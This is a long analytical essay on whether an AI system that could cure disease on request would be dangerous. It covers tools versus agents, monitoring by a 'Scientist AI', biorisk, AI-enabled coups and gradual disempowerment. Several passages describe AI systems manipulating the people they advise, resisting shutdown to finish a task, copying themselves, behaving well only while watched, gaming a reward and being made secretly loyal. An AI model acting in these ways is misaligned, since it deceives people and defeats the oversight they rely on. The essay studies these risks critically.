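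Armstrong adds that a plan scores well only if it works, so a plan that people abandon halfway would score badly. The highest-scoring plans would therefore be ones that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. If he is right, people could lose the ability to stop a project even though the tool that planned it took no action.

### Advice that gains nothing from a lie

A commenter replied to Armstrong that a tool reports which plans would score well if somebody followed them, and does not choose its report for the effect it will have. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler makes this precise by distinguishing advice chosen to produce a result from advice chosen for the result it would produce if the client accepted it.

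For example, suppose a harsh drug adds 12 months of life and a mild one adds 8. Patients who hear all the side effects accept the harsh drug 30% of the time and the mild one 90% of the time. An adviser that maximises the average gain across all patients compares 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 months, with 0.9 × 8, or 7.2 months. It could do better by hiding the harsh drug's side effects, because if this raised acceptance to 90%, the average gain would be 10.8 months. An adviser that maximises the average gain among patients who accept has no reason to hide them, because it compares 12 months with 8 however many patients accept.

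In principle, this removes the reason for manipulation. Drexler notes that the plan itself could still be harmful, and he expects competition to favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them. Training can have the same effect, because a developer who rewards a system for answers that users rate highly is partly rewarding it for getting its advice accepted.

Even honest advice from a tool might lead people to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) argues that a good plan makes full use of its owner's resources, and that the most powerful of these is the AI itself, so the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. For example, a tool might sensibly recommend that the hospital let it run the laboratory. One commenter objected that Google Maps does not give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask the way to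 Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only roads, and a tool that planned whole projects could easily recommend putting itself in charge. People could still refuse, though they might not want to.

### Why companies build agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives two reasons why he expects people to choose agents. The simpler one is commercial. Customers want results, just as a driver would rather be taken to a destination than given excellent directions. Having a person approve every step also slows the machine down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the program's overall speed.

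People who mostly approve things also become worse at checking them. In chess, humans working with programs helped for some years by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The argument about speed is much weaker in medicine. If a scientist takes a day to approve an experiment and the cells take 30 days to grow, removing the scientist saves only about 3% of the time.

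Gwern's other reason is that agents would be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to only answer, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has learned when action doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. A drug-screening tool might study a fixed list of molecules and predict which new ones will work, while an agent could pick each molecule to test after seeing the last result.

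Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number needed. Finding the weakest effective dose among 1,000 levels takes about 10 tests this way, because each test can rule out half of the remaining levels, but about 1,000 if the laboratory has to fix all the tests in advance. But a scientist who ran each test that a tool recommended would also need only about 10, and could refuse any of them. Many of the other choices on Gwern's list, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a calculation, happen inside the program and give it no power over the outside world. So the case that agents must be more intelligent seems weaker than the case that customers will pay more for them.

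As Gwern expected, leading AI products now act as agents that search the web, write and run programs, and operate other software through long tasks. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), one commenter credits Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in systems that mainly generate answers, but thinks Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

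Karnofsky had once guessed that the distinction explained why experts seemed unworried about AI, but by then he had stopped relying on it for that purpose. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reports that he came to think no established field had the relevant expertise. This changed his view of the experts but did not refute the case for tools.

The spread of agents is strong evidence against the idea that advanced AI will, by default, only answer questions. A company that owned a disease-curing system would probably let it act. But the spread of agents does not show that a system has to act to find cures, since a model that can operate a laboratory's software can also write a plan without carrying it out. Nor does it show that agents disobey, because an agent can act on a request, follow the intention behind it and stop when told to.

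People also disagree about how much agency these products show. *AGI isn't just a technology* uses "full agency" to mean pursuing goals and choosing one's own subgoals, such as preventing humans from interfering. One commenter below the post argues that language models already show a great deal of agency, because they produce plans that nobody asked for and can control robots without special training. Another replies that the models react to an input and then go silent, with no sign of a drive to change the world. Both could be right, because a system might be very good at long tasks and have no aims between them.

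### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues more broadly that AI could come to do everything people can do, at a superhuman level, without any general agent. Companies would instead have a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new services. Some would be agents, but with limited tasks. A service can have broad knowledge and still have a narrow job. An AI translator, for example, benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when the text is finished, and developers have reason to eliminate time spent on anything else.

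Soares warned that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world, or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating funding and treating patients, and that developers would automate these separately.

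For pancreatic cancer, one AI service might model RAS proteins, another might propose molecules that fit them, and a third might draft the trial. None of them would have the cure as its goal, so none would gain from staying switched on after finishing its part. Human oversight would remain because laws and institutional rules require it. AI could also help the overseers by predicting which parts of a plan people would object to or by looking for faults in other services' plans.

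If Drexler is right, the disease-curing system would resemble an industry more than a mind, and it could be general without having dangerous aims of its own.

Something still has to coordinate the services, and a coordinator with the goal of curing cancer might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. He expects people to keep doing the coordinating. Competition may force them to hand over very fast decisions, such as aiming a missile or trading shares, but strategies develop over months or years, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This is a good answer to Gwern for a single drug programme, but it is less reassuring if a company runs 5,000 programmes at once and its managers approve whatever option is at the top of each list.

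Drexler also found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system. Companies have since trained single language models that can read papers, write code and plan experiments, so the technology is less divided than he expected. However, users can still give separate copies separate jobs.

He does not claim that his model is safe in itself. He warns that linked services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and that no sharp line divides safe services from dangerous agents. He also thinks people will probably build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevents it.

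### Intelligence without ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, sees no reason to fear that even a single, very intelligent system would have ambitions of its own. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because their ancestors competed with one another, and Pinker thinks people who fear AI are projecting this history onto machines.

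Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines have not been through natural selection, so they would have no survival instinct unless somebody built one in.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a clever machine to hate or envy us. It is much weaker against the argument from instrumental goals, in which a system resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish. Russell raised this objection with LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, using the example of the coffee-fetching robot. LeCun replied that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee, and that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

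LeCun is right about the coffee example, but a system has a reason to stay switched on for as long as its task lasts, which might be three minutes for a coffee and ten years for a cure. A system that takes requests for any disease may also have another task waiting when it finishes. Dividing the work into short jobs, as Drexler proposes, would therefore probably do more for safety than the fact that machines did not evolve.

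Pinker also finds it hard to believe that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would be foolish enough to cause havoc by misreading a simple instruction. A disease-curing system would surely understand the request, but whether it acted on that understanding would depend on how its developers gave it goals.

### Goals in plain words

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think developers have found a safer way to do this. Their paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) concerns agents that are built around a language model and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. The model reads the file, works out what to do next and writes down the result.

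If an agent's goals were written in ordinary language, a developer could type "find a cure for pancreatic cancer that patients would be glad to take" instead of designing a numerical reward. Rewards are easy to get wrong. In an OpenAI experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand when it appeared to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera. People could also read the agent's plans, and somebody could notice if they included the sentence "copy myself to another computer before the official arrives".

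A commenter in the 2023 discussion of tools and agents argues that language models have changed the problem considerably. In 2017 Soares used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. The commenter expects that a robot controlled by a language model would simply fill the cauldron, without flooding the room or harming anyone, and would stop if asked. The commenter also argues that if the older view were right, the language models of 2023 would already have taken many instructions absurdly literally, and they mostly did not.

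This is probably the best evidence that a system could follow intentions as well as words, but it has limits. The language model that reads the file may have picked up tendencies in training that do not appear in any sentence, and the plan it writes down may not be what determines its actions. Developers have also gone back to using rewards to train many language agents to succeed at long tasks, so part of the old problem has returned. Another commenter in the same discussion said that none of this would matter if somebody trained a single-minded planner that was desperate to succeed.

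### Whether ordinary testing would be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to adopt AI slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system that misread requests would never reach a position of power. They imagine an AI told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Companies give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that lacks common sense would fail long before anyone let it run a cancer programme.

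Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies suffer for their mistakes. For example, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi business. For failures that tests miss, they recommend methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the access its job requires.

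This argument is convincing if Russell's example is taken literally. A system inclined to give tumours to healthy people would surely have done something terrible earlier, when asked to treat headaches. The argument is less convincing for rare failures. If a system does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while a million tasks in ordinary use would cause about 100 disasters.

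The testing argument is weakest against a system that behaves well only because somebody is watching or because it cannot yet do anything else, since more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can deal with during development and after release. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to defeat any such effort. Much of the disagreement is about whether abilities arrive gradually enough for people to catch deception while it is still clumsy.

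### Science without an agent

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, doubts that we should rely on catching it. He accepts that very capable agents could threaten humanity, and proposes doing the science without them. He and his colleagues set out the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and in June of that year he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

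The proposed system, called "Scientist AI", has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people. If the evidence supports a 20% chance that a drug will work, Scientist AI should report that figure, even to a frightened patient who wants to hear that the drug will work.

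Scientist AI could also help researchers choose experiments. Suppose it has two theories about why a pancreatic tumour stops responding to daraxonrasib, and gives each a probability of 50%. An experiment could show which theory is right if they predict opposite results, but not if they predict the same one. The system would identify the useful experiments, and people would decide whether to run them.

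Bengio's proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool, but it answers one of the objections to that idea more directly. Karnofsky assumed that software would lack goals unless programmers added them. Bengio thinks that current training methods tend to produce goals, because they teach systems to imitate people, who have goals, and because they reward success. Developers would therefore have to deliberately design a system without goals.

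Gwern's commercial argument still applies to this proposal. Anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and automatically carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to restrain agents instead. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

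If the limit were one in a million per action, an agent that took 10,000 actions during a drug programme would have at most about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. That figure depends on the estimates being right. They are hardest to get right for actions unlike anything in the data, and a programme to cure an incurable disease would presumably need such actions. The limit would also have to be much stricter if thousands of these programmes ran at once.

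## The case that an obedient system would still be dangerous

Suppose Bengio, Drexler or somebody else succeeds, and the disease-curing system does what its users mean, has no aims of its own and stops when they tell it to. Premise 4 could still be true, because people would decide what to ask for. Somebody might ask it to create a disease. A few people might use it to seize a country without anyone else's help. Or people might hand over so much of their work to it that governments and companies no longer had much reason to care what people wanted.

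### When somebody asks for a disease

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether people or machines end up using it. He thinks many people who find a machine rebellion implausible wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to fear. He doesn't claim that superhuman machines would stay obedient.

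In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks for a virus that spreads easily, kills most people it infects and evades vaccines, and for help making and releasing it. A system that followed the user's intentions would comply.

Developers would surely tell the system to obey them and refuse the cultist. Nielsen expects such refusals to fail somewhere, because armies and open-source groups will not all accept the same limits, and anyone can retrain a model that its developer has published. He cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus. He also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because understanding the world is a clear goal, whereas people must keep agreeing on what a system should refuse. His argument is weaker as long as one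 company runs the only disease-curing system on its own computers and nobody else has a copy.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the system would be difficult because medical knowledge is often "dual use", meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. Understanding how the body resists a disease includes understanding how that resistance fails. Vaccine designers need to know what the immune system recognises, and doctors need to know what makes an infection severe. A system without this knowledge could not cure infectious diseases on request. A system that cured only cancer might need less of it, which is one reason to prefer such a system. Harmful discoveries can also come from projects with harmless aims. In a case that Nielsen cites, researchers accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

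AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), from a research group that studies the future of AI, states the general argument without mentioning what machines want:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will markedly speed up their development.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Therefore AI poses an existential risk.

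The people involved need not intend harm. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who founded a company to detect new biological threats, says he worries most about an accidental release from a weapons programme.

The argument is weakest where it draws its conclusion, because AI would also speed up defences, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A disease-curing system would be an especially strong defence because, by definition, it could deliver a treatment for the cultist's virus as soon as somebody named the virus.

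However, the treatment might come too late. If infections double every five days, one case becomes a billion in 150 days. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the US regulator did not authorise it until December. The system might shorten testing, but factories would still have to make billions of doses, while an attacker needs only a few infections to start an epidemic. How quickly people can test, make and distribute a treatment therefore matters more to the defence than how clever the system is.

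### Why attacks are rare

Biological attacks are rare partly because, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains, the people who want to carry them out seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Suppose that one adult in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible and one in ten thousand could do the laboratory work. Among six billion adults, about 600 have the motive. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number who also have the skill is 0.06, so probably nobody has both. A machine that gave everyone the skill would raise the number to 600.

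The figures are invented, but at least one real group has had the motive. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science, and whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Its attacks killed dozens of people, mainly with nerve gas. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons killed nobody, even though it had money, laboratories and years to work on them.

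That failure fits the view of the laboratory practitioners in Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They focus on what limits an attacker most, such as access to facilities, while AI researchers tend to focus on the parts of the work AI could help with. The practitioners accept that AI lowers some barriers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. (It was one of a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy.)

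A random half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants any methods, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

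Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not easily tell. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

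The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a virologist's skills. It is weak evidence about a disease-curing system, which would make far fewer mistakes. If the system only gave written instructions, the cultist would still have to do the lab work by hand, which most of the participants failed to do. If it could order materials and direct laboratories by itself, the cultist would only have to pay for the work.

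### Could a disease kill everyone?

Nielsen considers the objection that biology may not allow a virus as bad as the one in his example, however good the laboratory. He admits nobody knows, but points out that each of the virus's properties already exists in some virus and that researchers are getting better at combining them. He also cites a strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects.

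The case of wild rabbits is less discouraging for humans. When Australia released myxoma virus in 1950, it killed almost every rabbit that caught it, but the species survived. Milder strains spread better because their hosts lived longer, and the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance. A designer might try to work around such limits, but could not test the virus on the whole human population beforehand. People can also close borders and stay at home.

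If a virus infected 90% of humanity and killed 90% of those it infected, about 1.6 billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1900. This would be the worst event in history, but probably not an existential one unless the survivors could never rebuild. Nielsen replies that failing infrastructure and war would kill many more. He also uses "existential risk" as shorthand for a range of disasters, including ones that kill "only" hundreds of millions, so he is not always arguing that humanity would go extinct.

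Nielsen's broader worry is that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Bostrom calls the claim that such a technology exists the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Besides viruses, Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would not recognise them, and several researchers have publicly abandoned work towards creating them. Another candidate is a nuclear weapon simple enough for small groups to build, which the weapons designer Ted Taylor thought possible.

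Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and there may not be one. If there is, a general system could find it sooner. Harmful requests could clearly cause a catastrophe either way, but the existential risk from them depends on whether such a recipe exists. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that it does should still take that risk seriously, given what is at stake.

### Why the harm could come first

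Weak links slow the economic gains from AI, but Jones observes that they may speed up the harm, because breaking a single part can stop a complicated system. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack doesn't require robots, and an economy growing at 2% a year is as vulnerable to it as one growing at 20%.

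In a talk in May 2026, Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending to prevent such harm. Economists infer from people's choices about risk that Americans value avoiding one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. As Jones says, the calculation doesn't account for whether the spending would work. He thinks about $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

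Some useful spending does not require advanced AI. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no binding rules requiring every private company that makes custom DNA to screen its orders and customers. It also recommends testing waste water and air for unusual pathogens, because health authorities often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. These measures would also work against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if no one ever attempts an attack. The center warns, however, that badly designed rules could slow medical research.

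AI companies can restrict who uses their systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei favours voluntary steps by companies and believes some government action will also be necessary. He is more cautious about government action because it can destroy economic value or coerce people who doubt the risks, some of whom may be right.

Strict limits on who can use a disease-curing system would prevent few cures. Patients need the drugs it designs but don't need to use it themselves, so a few hundred approved hospitals and laboratories could make all the requests. These limits would keep most cultists from using the system, but they would also leave a small number of people in control of a very powerful machine.

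### Power without helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but the elite troops they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a leader no longer needs people who might refuse. Senior officials in a government or an AI company might also gain sole access to superhuman planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They could use these abilities to gather more power until they could stage a coup. According to the paper's summary, heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do so, and established democracies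 would not be immune.

Obedience makes this danger worse. A machine with some resistance to abuse might refuse an order to arrest the opposition, as the troops in Moscow refused theirs, but a perfectly obedient one would not. Another danger, raised by Davidson and his co-authors, is that a company's leaders could make a system secretly loyal to themselves. Hospitals and ministries might use it for years and get exactly what they asked for, until those leaders gave it an order of their own.

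A disease-curing system would supply only intellectual labour, so a coup would still need people or robots to occupy buildings and guard prisoners. But the system could identify people likely to resist, break into their communications and plan around them, which might greatly reduce the number of helpers needed. Control of the cures would also give a government power over its opponents, because it could deny treatment to their children and so might not need many soldiers.

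Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. For example, if three companies supplied a country's army, police and courts, the head of one company would find it much harder to stage a coup.

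Sharing conflicts less than it seems to with the restrictions meant to stop the cultist. If ten institutions could all use the system and inspect one another's requests, a coup would be much harder, and nearly everyone who wants to release a virus would still be excluded. The arrangement would fail if the ten conspired, or if one of them took its copy away and ran it in secret. Parliaments and courts could reduce the second danger by demanding records of what each institution asks for, as long as they keep enough expertise of their own to understand the records.

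Whether a coup of this kind would be an existential catastrophe depends on how far the new regime spread and how long it lasted. A dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of the world free to oppose it, and it usually ends when officials desert, rivals invade, or the dictator dies. A regime with a large lead in AI might not fear desertion or invasion, and a disease-curing system could keep the dictator alive for a very long time. If such a regime controlled the whole world and could not be removed, humanity would permanently lose its prospects, even if nobody died in the coup. Permanent control of the world would be hard to achieve, though, and is much less likely than the initial coup.

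### When institutions stop needing people

Humanity might lose control of its future even if nobody tried to seize control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and governments now serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that they depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work.

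A country's health ministry might ask a disease-curing system to cut waiting times. Once the system had done so, the ministry might ask it to draw up the budget too, because its budgets would be better. A hospital company that still employed human managers could lose contracts to one that didn't. Politicians might ask for advice on health law, then for drafts, until nobody in parliament could follow the drafts without asking the system to explain them. The system would have met every request, and most of the requests would have been sensible. But if voters later wanted a different kind of health service, the people they elected might not know how to provide one.

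The same thing could happen to the economy as a whole. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers depend on wages for the money they spend. If machines do the work and labour's share of income falls, companies will have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. States might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. Machines could also replace police officers and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to act against their fellow citizens.

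Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, or at least lose ground to other ideologies. If AI systems create and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would correct one another. They argue, for example, that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Companies made rich by AI would also have money to spend on changing laws and public opinion.

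"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and healthier than ever but have less and less say over what happens. This could occur even if AI cured every disease. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines and their owners can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Obedience makes absolute disempowerment harder to explain. If every machine does what somebody asks, people must own or direct the machines that outbid everyone else, and those people would presumably not let themselves starve. The danger is then mainly to people who own no machines, much like the danger from concentrated power. However, Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, as owners leave more decisions to them and can no longer follow what they do. These owners could still give orders,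 but might not know what to ask for.

A system that obeys each user won't necessarily give users as a group what they want, just as drivers can get stuck in traffic even though every car obeys its driver. If people asked the system how to restore their influence, it might well produce an excellent plan, but the request would have to come from somebody able to carry out the plan. A company that followed it alone might lose customers to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from military rivals.

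Democratic control is probably a better answer than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians compete for their support because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. These cases are only partly reassuring, because retired people have working relatives and Norway still needs its teachers and soldiers. Norway was also a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that democratic institutions should be strengthened before they come under pressure. While most voters still have jobs and can go on strike, a legislature could, for example, require that humans hold certain offices or spread ownership of AI companies.

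*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. War, a financial crisis or a public revolt against AI could interrupt it. This is a fair objection to a prediction about the real world, but it is weaker once a disease-curing system exists, because much of that progress will already have happened.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for the change by measuring, for instance, how much of GDP goes to AI systems and how many major company decisions those systems make. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

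They regard the outcome as existential because it would be worldwide and permanent, and because people with no influence could eventually lose what they need to survive. Even relative disempowerment would count if it lasted forever, since humanity would have lost the ability to choose its own future. Permanence is the doubtful part, because in the early stages a country could reverse the change by hiring people back, though it would lose some efficiency. That becomes harder once people have lost the skills. If a country had trained no doctors, judges or army officers for forty years, only the machines could teach new ones.

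## Whether curing disease takes general intelligence

The economic argument and much of the argument about danger depend on the first two premises. Premise 1 is that curing any disease on request takes the whole range of research work. Premise 2 is that a system able to do all that work could do human intellectual work in general. If either is false, somebody might build a system that could cure disease but could not do most other work, such as practicing law or planning a coup.

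AI might produce cures in three ways. A narrow system could solve one part of the problem, human scientists could direct many AI tools, or one general system could do the research itself.

### What narrow systems cover

AlphaFold is the best example of a narrow system that works. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape determines what can stick to it. Measuring one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for nearly every protein in the human body.

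Transformer explains why this problem suited AI so well. Scientists had already measured a huge number of protein shapes and stored them in a standard format in the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind also knew what kind of answer it wanted, and scientists had instruments to check the predictions. Cancer research has no similar collection of tumours matched with cures, and no single kind of answer to aim for.

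AlphaFold helps mainly with the second of the seven steps from a request to a treated patient, finding a substance that acts on the target. It helps a little with the first, working out what drives the disease. But nobody can tell from the shape of a RAS protein whether blocking it will keep a patient alive.

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches of skin, is the most advanced drug with a claim to AI design. Takeda (2026), the company developing it, reported two large trials in which 71% and 69% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% and 13% on a dummy pill and 32% and 30% on an existing drug. In a later trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests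 BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These are strong results, but software contributed mainly to one step, designing the molecule. Researchers already knew the target, because Sotyktu acts on the same protein, TYK2. Zasocitinib's designers at Nimbus Therapeutics relied heavily on physics-based software that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind, which is AI only in a loose sense. After that, nearly 3,000 patients took part in the trials supporting Takeda's application.

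A narrow system can also save lives without curing anything. Nearly everyone whose breast cancer is found before it spreads survives at least five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs. The notes to Demsas's article cite a trial of AI for reading mammograms in which 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Earlier detection might save more lives than many new drugs, even though a system that only reads mammograms can't develop a cure on request.

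### Many tools with scientists in charge

Most drug companies that use AI combine several tools and leave the decisions to people. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib this way to treat a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. One AI program helped choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another helped design the molecule. AI therefore contributed to the first two steps of developing the drug, compared with one for zasocitinib.

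In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Xu and colleagues reported a 12-week trial of rentosertib with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the groups were small and the plausible ranges for the two results overlapped. The trial was mainly meant to test safety, so only a larger one can establish whether the drug works.

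Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1. Of these, 21 had succeeded, or about 88%, compared with the usual 40% to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

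If these figures hold up, AI has become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate but no better at predicting which ones will treat a disease. One would expect this from tools that mostly work on the second step, because even a well-designed molecule fails in phase 2 if it acts on the wrong target. However, ten drugs is a very small sample, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

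Other systems propose ideas as well as molecules. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, built a system called Robin from several AI agents that read papers, suggest experiments and analyse the results. In 2025 Robin suggested treating a common form of blindness with ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for another eye disease. Human researchers ran the experiments on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results. They were encouraging but did not show that the drug helps patients.

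Narrow tools can accomplish a lot under human direction because people supply whatever the tools lack. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's earlier projects kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Nobody would have thought to build a narrow tool to check for that. A disease-curing system that works without scientists has to handle surprises like this one, or at least tell a technician where to look.

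### Amodei's virtual biologist

Amodei imagines a general system from the start. By "powerful AI" he means a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, including biology, programming, engineering and writing. It could work by itself for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies. In medicine it would be a "virtual biologist" that designed experiments, invented new methods and told robots or people what to do. He stresses that it would do more than analyse data.

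Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five or ten depends on his view that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are new tools, such as CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He argues that a lack of talent limits how often they are made, because the same few people often make several of them and they often come from small projects that nobody expected much from. Many also could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. He therefore thinks that adding many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

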